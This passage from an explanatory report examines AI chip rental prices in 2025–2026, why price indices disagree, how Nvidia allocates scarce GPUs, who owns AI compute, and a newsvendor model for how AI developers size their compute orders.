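| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
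| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint price for a one-year contract fell by about a third, from $2.98 in late 2023 to $2.00 in late 2024. TSMC's new packaging lines had removed much of the bottleneck behind the first shortage. Cloud providers had spare chips and competed on price, partly because they wanted to earn what they could before newer chips arrived.

The easing is hard to dispute because lead times, resales and rents all moved in the same direction. Falling rents alone would be weaker evidence, since the H100 was ageing and customers will pay less for an old chip when they can soon rent a faster one. The easing was for ordinary customers, who could now find a few hundred chips without much trouble, while the largest laboratories were already planning clusters far bigger than those of 2023.

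### How rents climbed in 2026

The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40 per cent. In late 2025, most observers had expected rents to keep falling as clouds installed Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply.

SemiAnalysis attributed most of the rise to demand for running finished models. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes software by working through many steps, generate far more text than a chat does. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about three months. Image and video generators added to demand, as did companies running models that anyone can download.

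Supply was also limited by the price of ordinary computer memory, separate from the AI chips, which had risen to several times its level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new clusters because they no longer expected to make enough money from them.

By March it was almost impossible to rent H100s, H200s (a later version with more memory) or B200s (a Blackwell chip) for any length of time. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had nothing left. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to start up before August or September. Some customers paid $14 an hour for spot B200s on Amazon's cloud, while others sublet parts of their clusters. Despite the hardware's age, owners of H100s were renewing contracts at the rents they had charged two or three years earlier.

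Elon Musk said in 2023 that GPUs were harder to get than drugs, and in 2026 SemiAnalysis compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. SemiAnalysis is well placed to know because it helps AI laboratories find chips. But it also sells rental data and arranges deals, and a dramatic market is good for that business.

Companies also began securing chips as a precaution again. Tenants kept their on-demand chips because they might not get them back if they gave them up. Cloud companies hurried to buy hardware before prices rose further, which tightened supply again. AI laboratories renewed their leases on old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not become available to smaller tenants.

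Between January and October 2026, rents rose by about 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100. SemiAnalysis's price for one-year H100 contracts had already risen by about 35 per cent by April. The H200's rent rose much more than the H100's, although the two chips have the same processor. The H200's extra memory may explain part of the difference, since running large models often needs memory more than arithmetic, and how the indices work may explain another part.

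SemiAnalysis later also attributed the high rents to the way companies finance new chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Large AI laboratories and hyperscalers can borrow more easily than start-ups, and they had locked almost all the new chips into five-year contracts. As a result, there was hardly any market for rentals of less than three years for most of 2026. A start-up that wanted chips for a year had to compete for the few left over, and a handful of expensive deals could set the market price.

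Lenders helped create this situation. A neocloud usually borrows to buy chips, and a five-year tenant gives the lender confidence that rent will cover the debt. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, most banks still knew little about the rental market and relied on a tenant or guarantor with a strong credit rating. A neocloud with a choice of tenants would therefore prefer a five-year contract backed by a hyperscaler to one-year contracts with a dozen start-ups, even if the start-ups offered more per hour.

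### Why rental indices disagree

Published rents for an H200 in late 2026 vary widely by source. Silicon Data put the rent at $3.49 an hour in late October. The price provider Ornn put it at $6.53 on 24 November, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report. The month between the two dates probably doesn't explain the gap, because Ornn's figure had already fallen by 16 per cent from a November high, which works out at about $7.80.

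Price indices measure different things. Ornn tracks the prices of completed deals. Many others use the prices clouds post on their websites, which SemiAnalysis says often lag contract rents. Posted prices also include offers for chips that are no longer available. Indices also weight their sources differently. SemiAnalysis's composite index gives hyperscale clouds more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces.

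In the H100 table above, for example, SemiAnalysis's composite index slipped from $2.82 to $2.80 between January and March 2026, while the midpoint of its one-year contract range rose from $1.78 to $2.35. The index suggests a calm market, but the contract prices suggest a severe shortage. On-demand chips sold out during those months, so renters who needed chips had to sign contracts.

Deal-based prices have the opposite weakness. When few chips change hands, the deals may involve the most desperate tenants. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Ornn's spot rent for a B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in about six weeks of spring 2026. The gap between the B200 and the H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80 over the same period, so the H200's rent must have risen from about $2.03 to $3.15. By late November it had doubled again. Anyone who had to rent at spot prices paid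 the increase, but a laboratory with a five-year contract did not.

The 160 per cent rise in H200 rents can't belong with Silicon Data's price of $3.49, because together they would put the January rent at $1.34. That is below SemiAnalysis's entire range for the H100, an inferior chip. Applying a percentage from one index to a price from another gives meaningless results, but a rise within one index is still reasonable evidence of scarcity.

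### The fall in November 2026

On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 had fallen by 10 per cent in November (金融界, *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系*, 2026). This was the first monthly fall on record for many of the contracts. Ornn's prices had started falling earlier. By 24 November its B300 rent was about 24 per cent below its mid-October high, and its B200 rent was 8.8 per cent below an early-November high.

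SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, was among the first to cut prices. SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had lowered its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour per chip to $10–$12. That is close to what Anthropic and Google already paid for many more chips, so small tenants no longer had to pay a premium.

SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s, because Anthropic reportedly would not renew its lease. SpaceX offered the chips from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below Ornn's market price. Neither company had confirmed the price cuts or the H200 decision when 自由時報 reported them. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the first fixed terms of some of its SpaceX contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's reasons were unclear, but it may have been giving up old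 chips because it had newer ones coming, in which case the decision would be weak evidence about its total need for compute.

### New supply or the start of a glut

SemiAnalysis interprets the fall as the return of a working market. In its account, demand was still strong, but new chips were finally becoming available on short contracts, and more deals at realistic prices replaced the few distorted ones. It pointed to three sources of supply, which 华尔街见闻 lists:

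- **Nvidia's partners:** a programme with several smaller cloud companies was bringing more than 600 megawatts into use, most of it for contracts of one to three years.
- **SpaceX:** it was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to offer capacity for short-term rental without finding the tenants first.
- **Chips leaving overseas customers:** a new US rule on remote access had left about 300 megawatts in search of new tenants.

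At 480 GB300s per megawatt, the first and third would hold more than 400,000 of them, although some of the hardware is probably older. Buyers could now arrange to rent 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and bargain over the price, so the wait was about two months. In April it had been at least four, because buyers had booked everything until August or September. The shorter wait is better evidence of easing than the fall in rents, because it concerns what a buyer can get.

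Investors worried that the same facts signalled the start of a glut. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, lists several of the reasons. SemiAnalysis itself had told clients on 24 November that it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown". JPMorgan had estimated in June that makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. Shares of CoreWeave and another neocloud, Nebius, fell 11 per cent in a day. Both have large debts, so a long fall in rents would hurt them more than it would hurt Google.

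There were also reports of unused hardware. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before it was published. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suggested that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly renting them out. This resembles the resales of early 2024 and is to be expected after months of precautionary booking.

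The stronger reason to worry about a glut is that growth in customers' spending on AI has slowed. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, pointed out that chip rents had risen during 2026, while the price of AI-generated text had plunged because of cheaper models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. People used much more AI, but growth in spending had slowed sharply, especially among the businesses that used it most. Developers can pay high rents with investors' money for a while, but if customers' spending doesn't catch up, they will eventually have to rent fewer chips or pay less for them.

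However, JPMorgan's forecast is weaker evidence of a glut than it looks. Shipments would grow by 43 per cent in 2027, compared with 61 per cent in 2026, when rents soared. New chips are faster, so computing capacity will grow faster than shipments, but this was also true in 2026. There would be a glut only if growth in demand slowed by more than growth in supply. People who predicted a glut in late 2025 were proved wrong within months, and TSMC still expected chip supply to be tighter in 2027.

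New buildings could even make chips scarcer. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in an advanced stage of construction for delivery in 2027, most of them more than half finished. They suggested that the shortage could shift from powered buildings to chips, because companies would need hardware to fill the new space. The forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, which has been consistently optimistic about the market, and one investor expected little more than half as much construction in 2027.

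Musk offered a third interpretation, that the rental market had split in two. He said rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections and falling only for clusters below about 5,000 chips, where network speed matters less. The average rent could therefore fall even while the clusters needed for training became more expensive.

This is plausible, because a training run can't combine small clusters in different places without losing much of their speed. The claim also serves Musk's interests, since his company rents out large clusters. He supported it by publicly looking for GB300s to rent, but he wanted them to run his Grok models for users, which would free SpaceX's own Colossus 2 data centre for training. He also would accept only chips that were already running. His search therefore shows that capacity was scarce in early December, but it is weak evidence about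 rents for large training clusters in 2027.

SemiAnalysis's example of 20,000 GB300s from February counts against Musk's dividing line of 5,000, since a buyer that large could apparently negotiate. Both could still be right if large clusters were hard to get immediately but easier to get a few months ahead. SemiAnalysis's explanation seems the best supported of the three so far, because it explains both the shorter waits and the lower rents. One month of falling prices is limited evidence, though, and Ornn's H200 rent in late November was still about three times its early March level.

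## How scarce chips are shared out

Rental prices for AI chips rise and fall with demand, but Nvidia says it doesn't change its own prices in a shortage. It therefore has to decide which customers get chips first and how many each gets.

### Why Nvidia doesn't sell to the highest bidder

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company does not sell chips to the highest bidder. "We never do that", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, calling it "a bad business practice". He said Nvidia quotes a price and keeps to it even if demand "goes through the roof". Huang resigned in November, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over until Nvidia finds a permanent successor. That successor may take a different view of the policy.

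The policy costs Nvidia a lot of money. Its data-centre business took in $14.51 billion from August to October 2023, when buyers were waiting months for H100s. Prices 20 per cent higher would have brought in another $2.9 billion for the same hardware, almost all of it profit.

Huang's reason was that he wanted Nvidia to be "dependable". Nvidia brings out a new chip every year and wants customers to plan their businesses around it, which is easier if they trust the price. Nvidia probably has other reasons too. A customer that has to pay double in a shortage is more likely to try AMD's chips or design its own. An auction would also send most of the chips to the hyperscalers, which have the most money, and several of them make competing chips.

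Nvidia's prices are steady but high. Its gross margin is about 70 per cent, so a chip that sells for $35,000 costs the company roughly $10,500. Pascal reported in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* that Nvidia was raising prices somewhat in 2023, which doesn't fit Huang's account. If Nvidia did raise prices, the increases were too small to end the queue.

### The reported criteria

Nvidia has described part of its system publicly. The rest comes from Pascal's post and its mostly anonymous sources.

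| What helps a buyer | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering early | Huang, 2026 | Documented as Nvidia's stated policy |
| Having a data centre ready | Huang, 2026 | Documented as Nvidia's stated policy |
| Having an attractive final user | Pascal, 2023 | Hearsay, with one example |
| Paying more up front | Pascal, 2023 | Hearsay |
| Not making rival chips | Pascal, 2023 | Speculation, by Pascal's own account |

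Huang said that Nvidia works out a forecast with each customer and then serves orders on a "first in, first out" basis. He confirmed that he had dinner with Elon Musk and Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, but denied a story that they had begged him for GPUs there, saying they "just had to place an order".

Nvidia makes an exception when a buyer isn't ready. Suppose one company orders 10,000 chips in January for a building that opens in September, and another orders 10,000 in March for a building that opens in June. Nvidia may serve the second company first, since the first would only store the chips. This makes sense in a shortage, but it also gives Nvidia discretion that outsiders can't easily check.

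Pascal heard that Nvidia gives each cloud provider an allocation of chips and sometimes adds to it for a particular customer, so the final user matters. For example, if Microsoft wanted 10,000 H100s for the start-up Inflection, they might not count against Microsoft's general allocation. Nvidia reportedly preferred famous companies and start-ups with strong pedigrees. A cloud executive cited Inflection, which was testing a huge cluster at CoreWeave, and noted that Nvidia had invested in both companies. One example from an anonymous executive doesn't prove much, especially as Inflection had raised $1.3 billion and could have impressed any supplier.

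The claim about money up front is easier to believe, because most suppliers prefer large, safe customers who pay early. Favoring early payers would also bring back part of the auction that Huang rejected, since a rich buyer that couldn't offer more per chip could still offer better terms.

The evidence that Nvidia punishes makers of rival chips is weak. Pascal named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies Nvidia would rather not give large allocations to. But Microsoft was one of the two largest buyers of H100s in 2023, according to the research firm Omdia. Google and Amazon each got a third as many, though they could also use their own chips and may have ordered fewer. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, worth about $15 billion, by August 2024.

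### "We allocate fairly"

In February 2024 Huang told an analyst on an earnings call, "We allocate fairly." He added that Nvidia tried to avoid allocating "unnecessarily", which probably meant sending chips to customers who couldn't use them yet. Robison (2024) explained in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply* that customers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need or turn to AMD. Nvidia therefore had a reason to call its system fair whether or not it was.

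Huang didn't define "fairly", and his 2024 account doesn't quite match his 2026 one. On the 2024 call, he said that cloud providers knew in advance their quantities "and of course allocation". A simple queue would have no allocations, because each customer's turn would depend only on when it ordered. The two accounts fit together if Nvidia settles roughly how many chips each large customer will get during forecasting, then fills the orders in sequence. In that case, the shares are mostly decided in private talks before anyone places an order. Musk's 2023 remark that Nvidia had kindly given priority to some of Tesla's orders also suggests that Nvidia didn't follow a strict queue.

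French and US competition authorities have been investigating Nvidia, but neither had announced a finding about how it allocates chips as of the latest reports. French investigators raided its offices in September 2023. In July 2026, the official in charge said the French investigation was almost over but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The French authority's published concern was dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software rather than who gets chips.

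Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported in October that the US Justice Department was continuing its years-long inquiry into Nvidia's business practices and reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* mentions concerns about "pressure on customers", which could mean threats to withhold chips or something else.

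Justice Department officials were also asking whether Nvidia had structured a licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid an antitrust review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to a Chinese summary by DoNews, in November the news site Semafor reported no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang.

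### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

CoreWeave is the usual example of a company that Nvidia favoured. It was the first cloud provider to offer H100s, in early 2023. Microsoft and Oracle announced theirs in March and Google in May. Pascal thought Nvidia had given CoreWeave an early allocation because Nvidia wanted more competition among cloud providers and had invested in CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's $100 million order for H100s in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, can explain why it got them first, but not how it got so many during a severe shortage. At $35,000 each, $100 million buys fewer than 3,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave installed about 44,000 in 2023. That is nearly as many as Omdia estimated for Google or Amazon, though CoreWeave had started the year with only 17,000 GPUs of all kinds. CoreWeave may have placed more large orders before the rush. If it didn't,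 Nvidia probably favoured it.

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia doesn't give neoclouds priority, but also that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Patel asked how both could be true. Huang replied that neoclouds come to Nvidia with a business plan and some expertise, and that Nvidia invests if they need money to get started. His reply explained the investments, but he said little about how Nvidia allocates chips.

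Nvidia has a good reason to want more cloud companies, because a few very large customers can demand lower prices and replace Nvidia's chips with their own. Hyperscalers already pay 5 to 10 per cent less for servers than neoclouds do, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI. In Sequoia Capital's June 2026 interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said Huang was funding neoclouds to stop the hyperscalers from controlling all the world's compute. He argued that a GPU sold to CoreWeave today weakens Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium five years from now. He also said Huang needs to steer allocations towards neoclouds, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*. This is an analyst's reading of Huang's motives, but it fits what Nvidia has done.

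Nvidia has reportedly invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and promised a backstop of up to $6.3 billion to cover part of the loss if business went badly. It has offered similar support for other neoclouds' debts. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes the aim as giving more companies access to compute.

These investments create a possible conflict of interest, because Nvidia can raise the value of a company it partly owns by sending it scarce chips. Nvidia's direct gain from CoreWeave is small, since its $2 billion investment equals about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for one quarter of 2026. Nvidia has much more to gain by preventing the hyperscalers from becoming too powerful.

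Nvidia's investments in AI developers are larger, reportedly up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. When a developer spends this money on Nvidia's chips, directly or through a cloud company, the money returns to Nvidia as revenue. Huang said Nvidia avoids picking winners by investing in all the leading developers. That may work for investments, but during a shortage a chip that goes to one developer is not available to another.

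### Nvidia's own supplier

Nvidia also has to compete for packaging capacity at TSMC. It has booked 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, and AMD have the next-largest bookings. Nvidia's booking is about 50 per cent larger than Epoch AI's estimate of what the four leading designers together used in 2025.

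Nvidia's share of the wafers TSMC packages in 2026 may be well over half. If TSMC added as much monthly capacity in 2026 as in 2025, it would package a little over a million wafers, and Nvidia would have about 80 per cent of them. TSMC would need to package about 1.5 million for Nvidia's share to be only slightly more than half.

Nvidia gets this capacity partly by promising to pay for it. Dwarkesh Patel said Nvidia had almost $100 billion of purchase commitments to chip factories, memory makers and packaging companies by April 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected the total to reach $250 billion. Huang said he also persuades suppliers' chief executives to expand by explaining how large he expects the industry to become. He said they believe him because Nvidia has enough customers to sell whatever they make. A start-up would struggle to offer suppliers the same assurance, even with a better chip.

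In the same interview Huang said that packaging was "in fairly good shape". Three months later, TSMC's chief executive said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Demand may have risen in between, but both statements could also have been true at once, since a company that has booked most of the lines will notice a shortage less than its competitors do. Nvidia needs the capacity to fill its orders, so the size of its booking doesn't show that it meant to shut competitors out, though the effect on AMD is much the same whether it did or not.

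### What Google and Amazon gain from their own chips

Google and Amazon don't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate them their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. They also avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, though it is unclear how much this saves. Huang argued that it saves very little, because designers of custom chips pay partners such as Broadcom, whose margins are about 65 per cent. A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $33,300 at a 70 per cent margin and $28,600 at a 65 per cent margin, a difference of 14 per cent.

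Epoch AI's figures suggest that Google saves much more than 14 per cent by using TPUs instead of Nvidia's chips. In 2025 it spent $12 to $13 billion on about two million TPUs, or roughly $6,000 each. An average TPU is about as fast as an H100, since Google received about four million TPUs in 2024 and 2025 and its whole TPU fleet amounts to almost four million H100e. The GB200s it ordered cost about $37,500 each, or $15,000 per H100e, so Google paid less than half as much for the same computing power with TPUs. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Google's own engineering costs, and the GB200 price may include other equipment. But those costs would have to be very large to reduce the saving to 14 per cent.

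In-house chips still need wafers and packaging from TSMC, and they use the same high-bandwidth memory as other companies' chips. Omdia's Galabov (2026), in *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot*, said in February that the availability of memory was "very poor" and that prices were 70 per cent higher than a year earlier. One analyst quoted by Epoch AI said that Google was buying large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs because it didn't have enough TPUs to fill its data centres. Google and Amazon would need some GPUs even if they had enough chips of their own, because many of their cloud customers want them.

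Google now has to divide scarce chips between its own laboratory and customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's seventh-generation TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom expected to supply it with a gigawatt's worth in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt's worth is about 600,000 chips, or 10 to 20 per cent of the year's production. Google's laboratory can't use those chips, which will help train models that compete with its own.

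### Who ended up with the chips

The best-known figures for the 2023 shortage come from Omdia's *Cloud and Data Center Market Update*, which SiliconANGLE (2023) covered that November. Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft would each receive 150,000 H100s by the end of the year, three times as many as Google, Amazon and Oracle would each get, according to TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing*. The Chinese company Tencent also got about 50,000.

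TechSpot reads the six buyers' estimates as totals to the end of the year. This is more plausible than the reading in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, which treats a similar total as Nvidia's sales for a single quarter. The six estimates already add up to 500,000, which would leave none of that quarter's chips for CoreWeave and everyone else.

In August 2023, Pascal guessed how many chips the five American companies wanted, and all five received more. Meanwhile, Dell, Lenovo and HPE, which sell servers to ordinary companies, couldn't get enough.

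Omdia roughly estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Meta had said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 H100s or similar chips that year. Omdia may have counted only part of the year, so its figures are a better guide to the ranking than to the totals.

Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five hyperscalers rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The breakdown below combines several of its estimates for the end of 2025, and the smaller shares are approximate.

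| Owner | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Google | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 46% |
| Chinese companies | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 3% |
| Everyone else | 17% |

The Chinese share comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China during 2024 and 2025. Including those chips could more than double the Chinese total.

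Nvidia's allocations only partly explain the hyperscalers' large share of compute. The hyperscalers own about 60 per cent of the compute in Nvidia's chips, and 71 per cent of the total when Google's and Amazon's own chips are included. Epoch AI notes that Google has more compute than anyone else because of its TPUs.

Nvidia's sales became more concentrated for a while despite its support for neoclouds. Large cloud providers made up about 45 per cent of its data-centre revenue in mid-2024 and about 50 per cent for most of 2025. Their share fell in the quarter that ended in January 2026 because sales to other customers grew faster. It was slightly over 50 per cent that quarter even with Meta included. Without Nvidia's help, the neoclouds might have had far fewer chips, but that can't be measured.

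### What renting means for OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has rented mainly from Google and Amazon. Renting spares them the cost of buying chips and buildings, but Dylan Patel put the rent for a gigawatt of capacity at roughly $10 billion a year.

A developer that rents chips depends on its cloud provider's place in the queue as well as its own budget. If Nvidia sends Oracle fewer chips than it ordered, OpenAI, which rents from Oracle, may have to wait. The provider may also want the chips for its own products, as when Microsoft served its Copilot assistant before its cloud customers in 2026. Long contracts protect the capacity a developer has already booked, but they don't oblige the provider to supply more.

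Google and Amazon also invested in Anthropic early on, and Huang said Anthropic used their compute in return. He regretted that Nvidia hadn't been able to do the same, since no venture capital firm would have put $5 to $10 billion into an AI laboratory at that stage. The arrangement gave Anthropic money and a supply of chips outside Nvidia's queue. It also made Anthropic dependent on two companies that sell competing models, and its engineers had to learn to work with different kinds of chip. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic has done almost all of its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, on TPUs.

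Oracle also depends on OpenAI, its largest cloud customer. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about half of the Nvidia compute Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to one site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI. Oracle would have trouble finding another tenant of that size, so OpenAI has some bargaining power even though it doesn't own the chips.

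## Ordering chips before demand is known

AI developers have to decide how much compute to buy long before they know how much customers will pay for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that data centres take one to two years to build, so his company already had to choose its capacity for 2027. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025), he didn't know whether Anthropic's annual revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026.

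Buyers usually sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for a fixed amount of capacity for a fixed term whether or not they use it, so overestimating demand is expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that on such terms Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, although it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

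Anthropic's own customers had committed to much less in June 2026, only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

### The newsvendor rule

Economists study this problem using the example of a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses some profit on each sale missed by buying too few papers, written Cu (for "under"), and loses the purchase price of each unsold paper, written Co (for "over").

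The way to solve it is to consider one more paper at a time. If the seller already has q papers, another is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, multiplied by Cu, is larger than the chance of being stuck with it, multiplied by Co. Each extra paper is less likely to sell than the last, so the seller should stop when the two sides are equal:

P(demand > q) × Cu = P(demand ≤ q) × Co

The two probabilities add up to one, so this becomes:

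P(demand ≤ q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described a hypothetical AI company that spends $50 billion on compute for inference and earns $150 billion from it. Each dollar of compute brings in three dollars, so the company loses two dollars of profit for every dollar of compute it is short (Cu = 2) and one dollar for every dollar of compute that sits idle (Co = 1). The ratio Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) is 2 ÷ 3, so the company should order up to the 67th percentile of demand, which is enough to meet demand in 67 per cent of possible futures.

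Large buyers usually measure capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Suppose a company thinks demand is equally likely to be any whole number of gigawatts from 1 to 9, and each gigawatt it orders gains 2 units of profit if needed and loses 1 if idle. The company should order 6 gigawatts, one more than the middle value. The sixth has a 4 in 9 chance of being needed and a 5 in 9 chance of sitting idle, so its expected gain is 8/9 and its expected loss is 5/9. A seventh would only break even.

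### Bankruptcy, resale and the price of waiting

The rule assumes that the company can survive a bad year. Suppose a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year to rent and brings in $30 billion if customers use it, and the company has $10 billion in the bank. If it orders six gigawatts and demand turns out to be only one, it will owe $60 billion, have only $40 billion, and go bankrupt. It can order at most four gigawatts and still survive that case. With another $20 billion from investors, it could safely order six. The right order therefore depends on the company's cash as well as its forecast.

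Anthropic uses a test of this kind. Amodei said the company wanted to buy an amount it could pay for even in the "10th percentile scenario", meaning a future worse than about nine in ten of those it considers possible. The fuller quotation in The Decoder is about whether Anthropic could pay, not how much it would need, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes this as planning around low growth. In the example, buying four gigawatts passes the test even though demand in the bad case is only one gigawatt.

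Resale and late purchases change the answer too, because they change what a mistake costs.

| Situation | Cu | Co | Order up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 2 | 1 | 67th percentile |
| The buyer can sublet idle chips for 60% of their cost | 2 | 0.4 | 83rd percentile |
| The buyer can get more chips later at double the price | 1 | 1 | 50th percentile |
| The buyer can get more chips later for 50% extra | 0.5 | 1 | 33rd percentile |

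Subletting makes it cheaper to order too many chips. So does using spare inference chips for research, and Amodei pointed out that a developer with too few customers can at least train stronger models. Subletting is less reliable if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because many developers will then be trying to sublet at once.

Rising rents can remove the cost of over-ordering (Co). If a company can sublet an idle chip for more than it pays, Co is negative and the company should order as many chips as it can finance. Owners of spare chips were in roughly this position in mid-2026.

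The option to buy capacity later reduces how much a company should order in advance. If it can still rent what it needs for 50 per cent extra, it loses only 50 cents on each dollar of capacity it didn't order, instead of two dollars of profit, so it should order less than it expects to need. Whether Anthropic was too cautious therefore depends largely on what late capacity cost and whether it could get enough.

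### Early orders at Microsoft and Meta

Some of the best-timed orders came from companies that weren't trying to predict a chatbot boom. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced in 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. By 2023 it had linked tens of thousands of A100s for OpenAI's work. Microsoft knew who would use the machines, and it could rent GPUs to other cloud customers if OpenAI failed.

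Microsoft moved early once but later lost its lead. The Information reported in April 2026 that the company had slowed its AI spending and was trying to catch up.

Meta ordered its H100s in 2022 partly to train the recommendation system for Reels, its rival to TikTok. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had fallen behind TikTok in short videos because it lacked the GPUs for this training. To avoid another shortage, he decided to order enough chips for Reels and then double the amount in case another use came along. That use turned out to be large language models, and Meta became one of the two largest buyers of H100s in 2023.

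Zuckerberg said the decision to order the chips came from having made a mistake before. The order was safer than it looked because Meta could use the chips for recommendations if it had no other use for them. But shareholders thought the company was spending too much, which was part of the reason its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022.

### OpenAI's contracts and Anthropic's caution

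By late 2025 OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to Fortune. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2026 interview that besides its usual cloud providers, OpenAI had signed with companies such as SoftBank's energy business, which had never built a data centre. He said most of OpenAI's contracts ran for five years (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

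For about four months, he said, suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell as investors worried that OpenAI, the companies' largest customer, couldn't pay. Those doubts faded after OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026. A developer that wants to order early therefore also has to convince its suppliers that it can pay.

Amodei thought some rivals were "YOLOing" (from "you only live once") but wouldn't name them. He explained his own policy to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. Meeting that demand might require $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract.

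Amodei said that if revenue reached only $800 billion, there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". With fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the year's compute bill.

This is a good argument against ordering $1 trillion of compute a year, but Amodei noted that nobody could have supplied that much. The argument has little bearing on whether Anthropic should have ordered a few more gigawatts. He said the company had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", but not for another year of tenfold growth.

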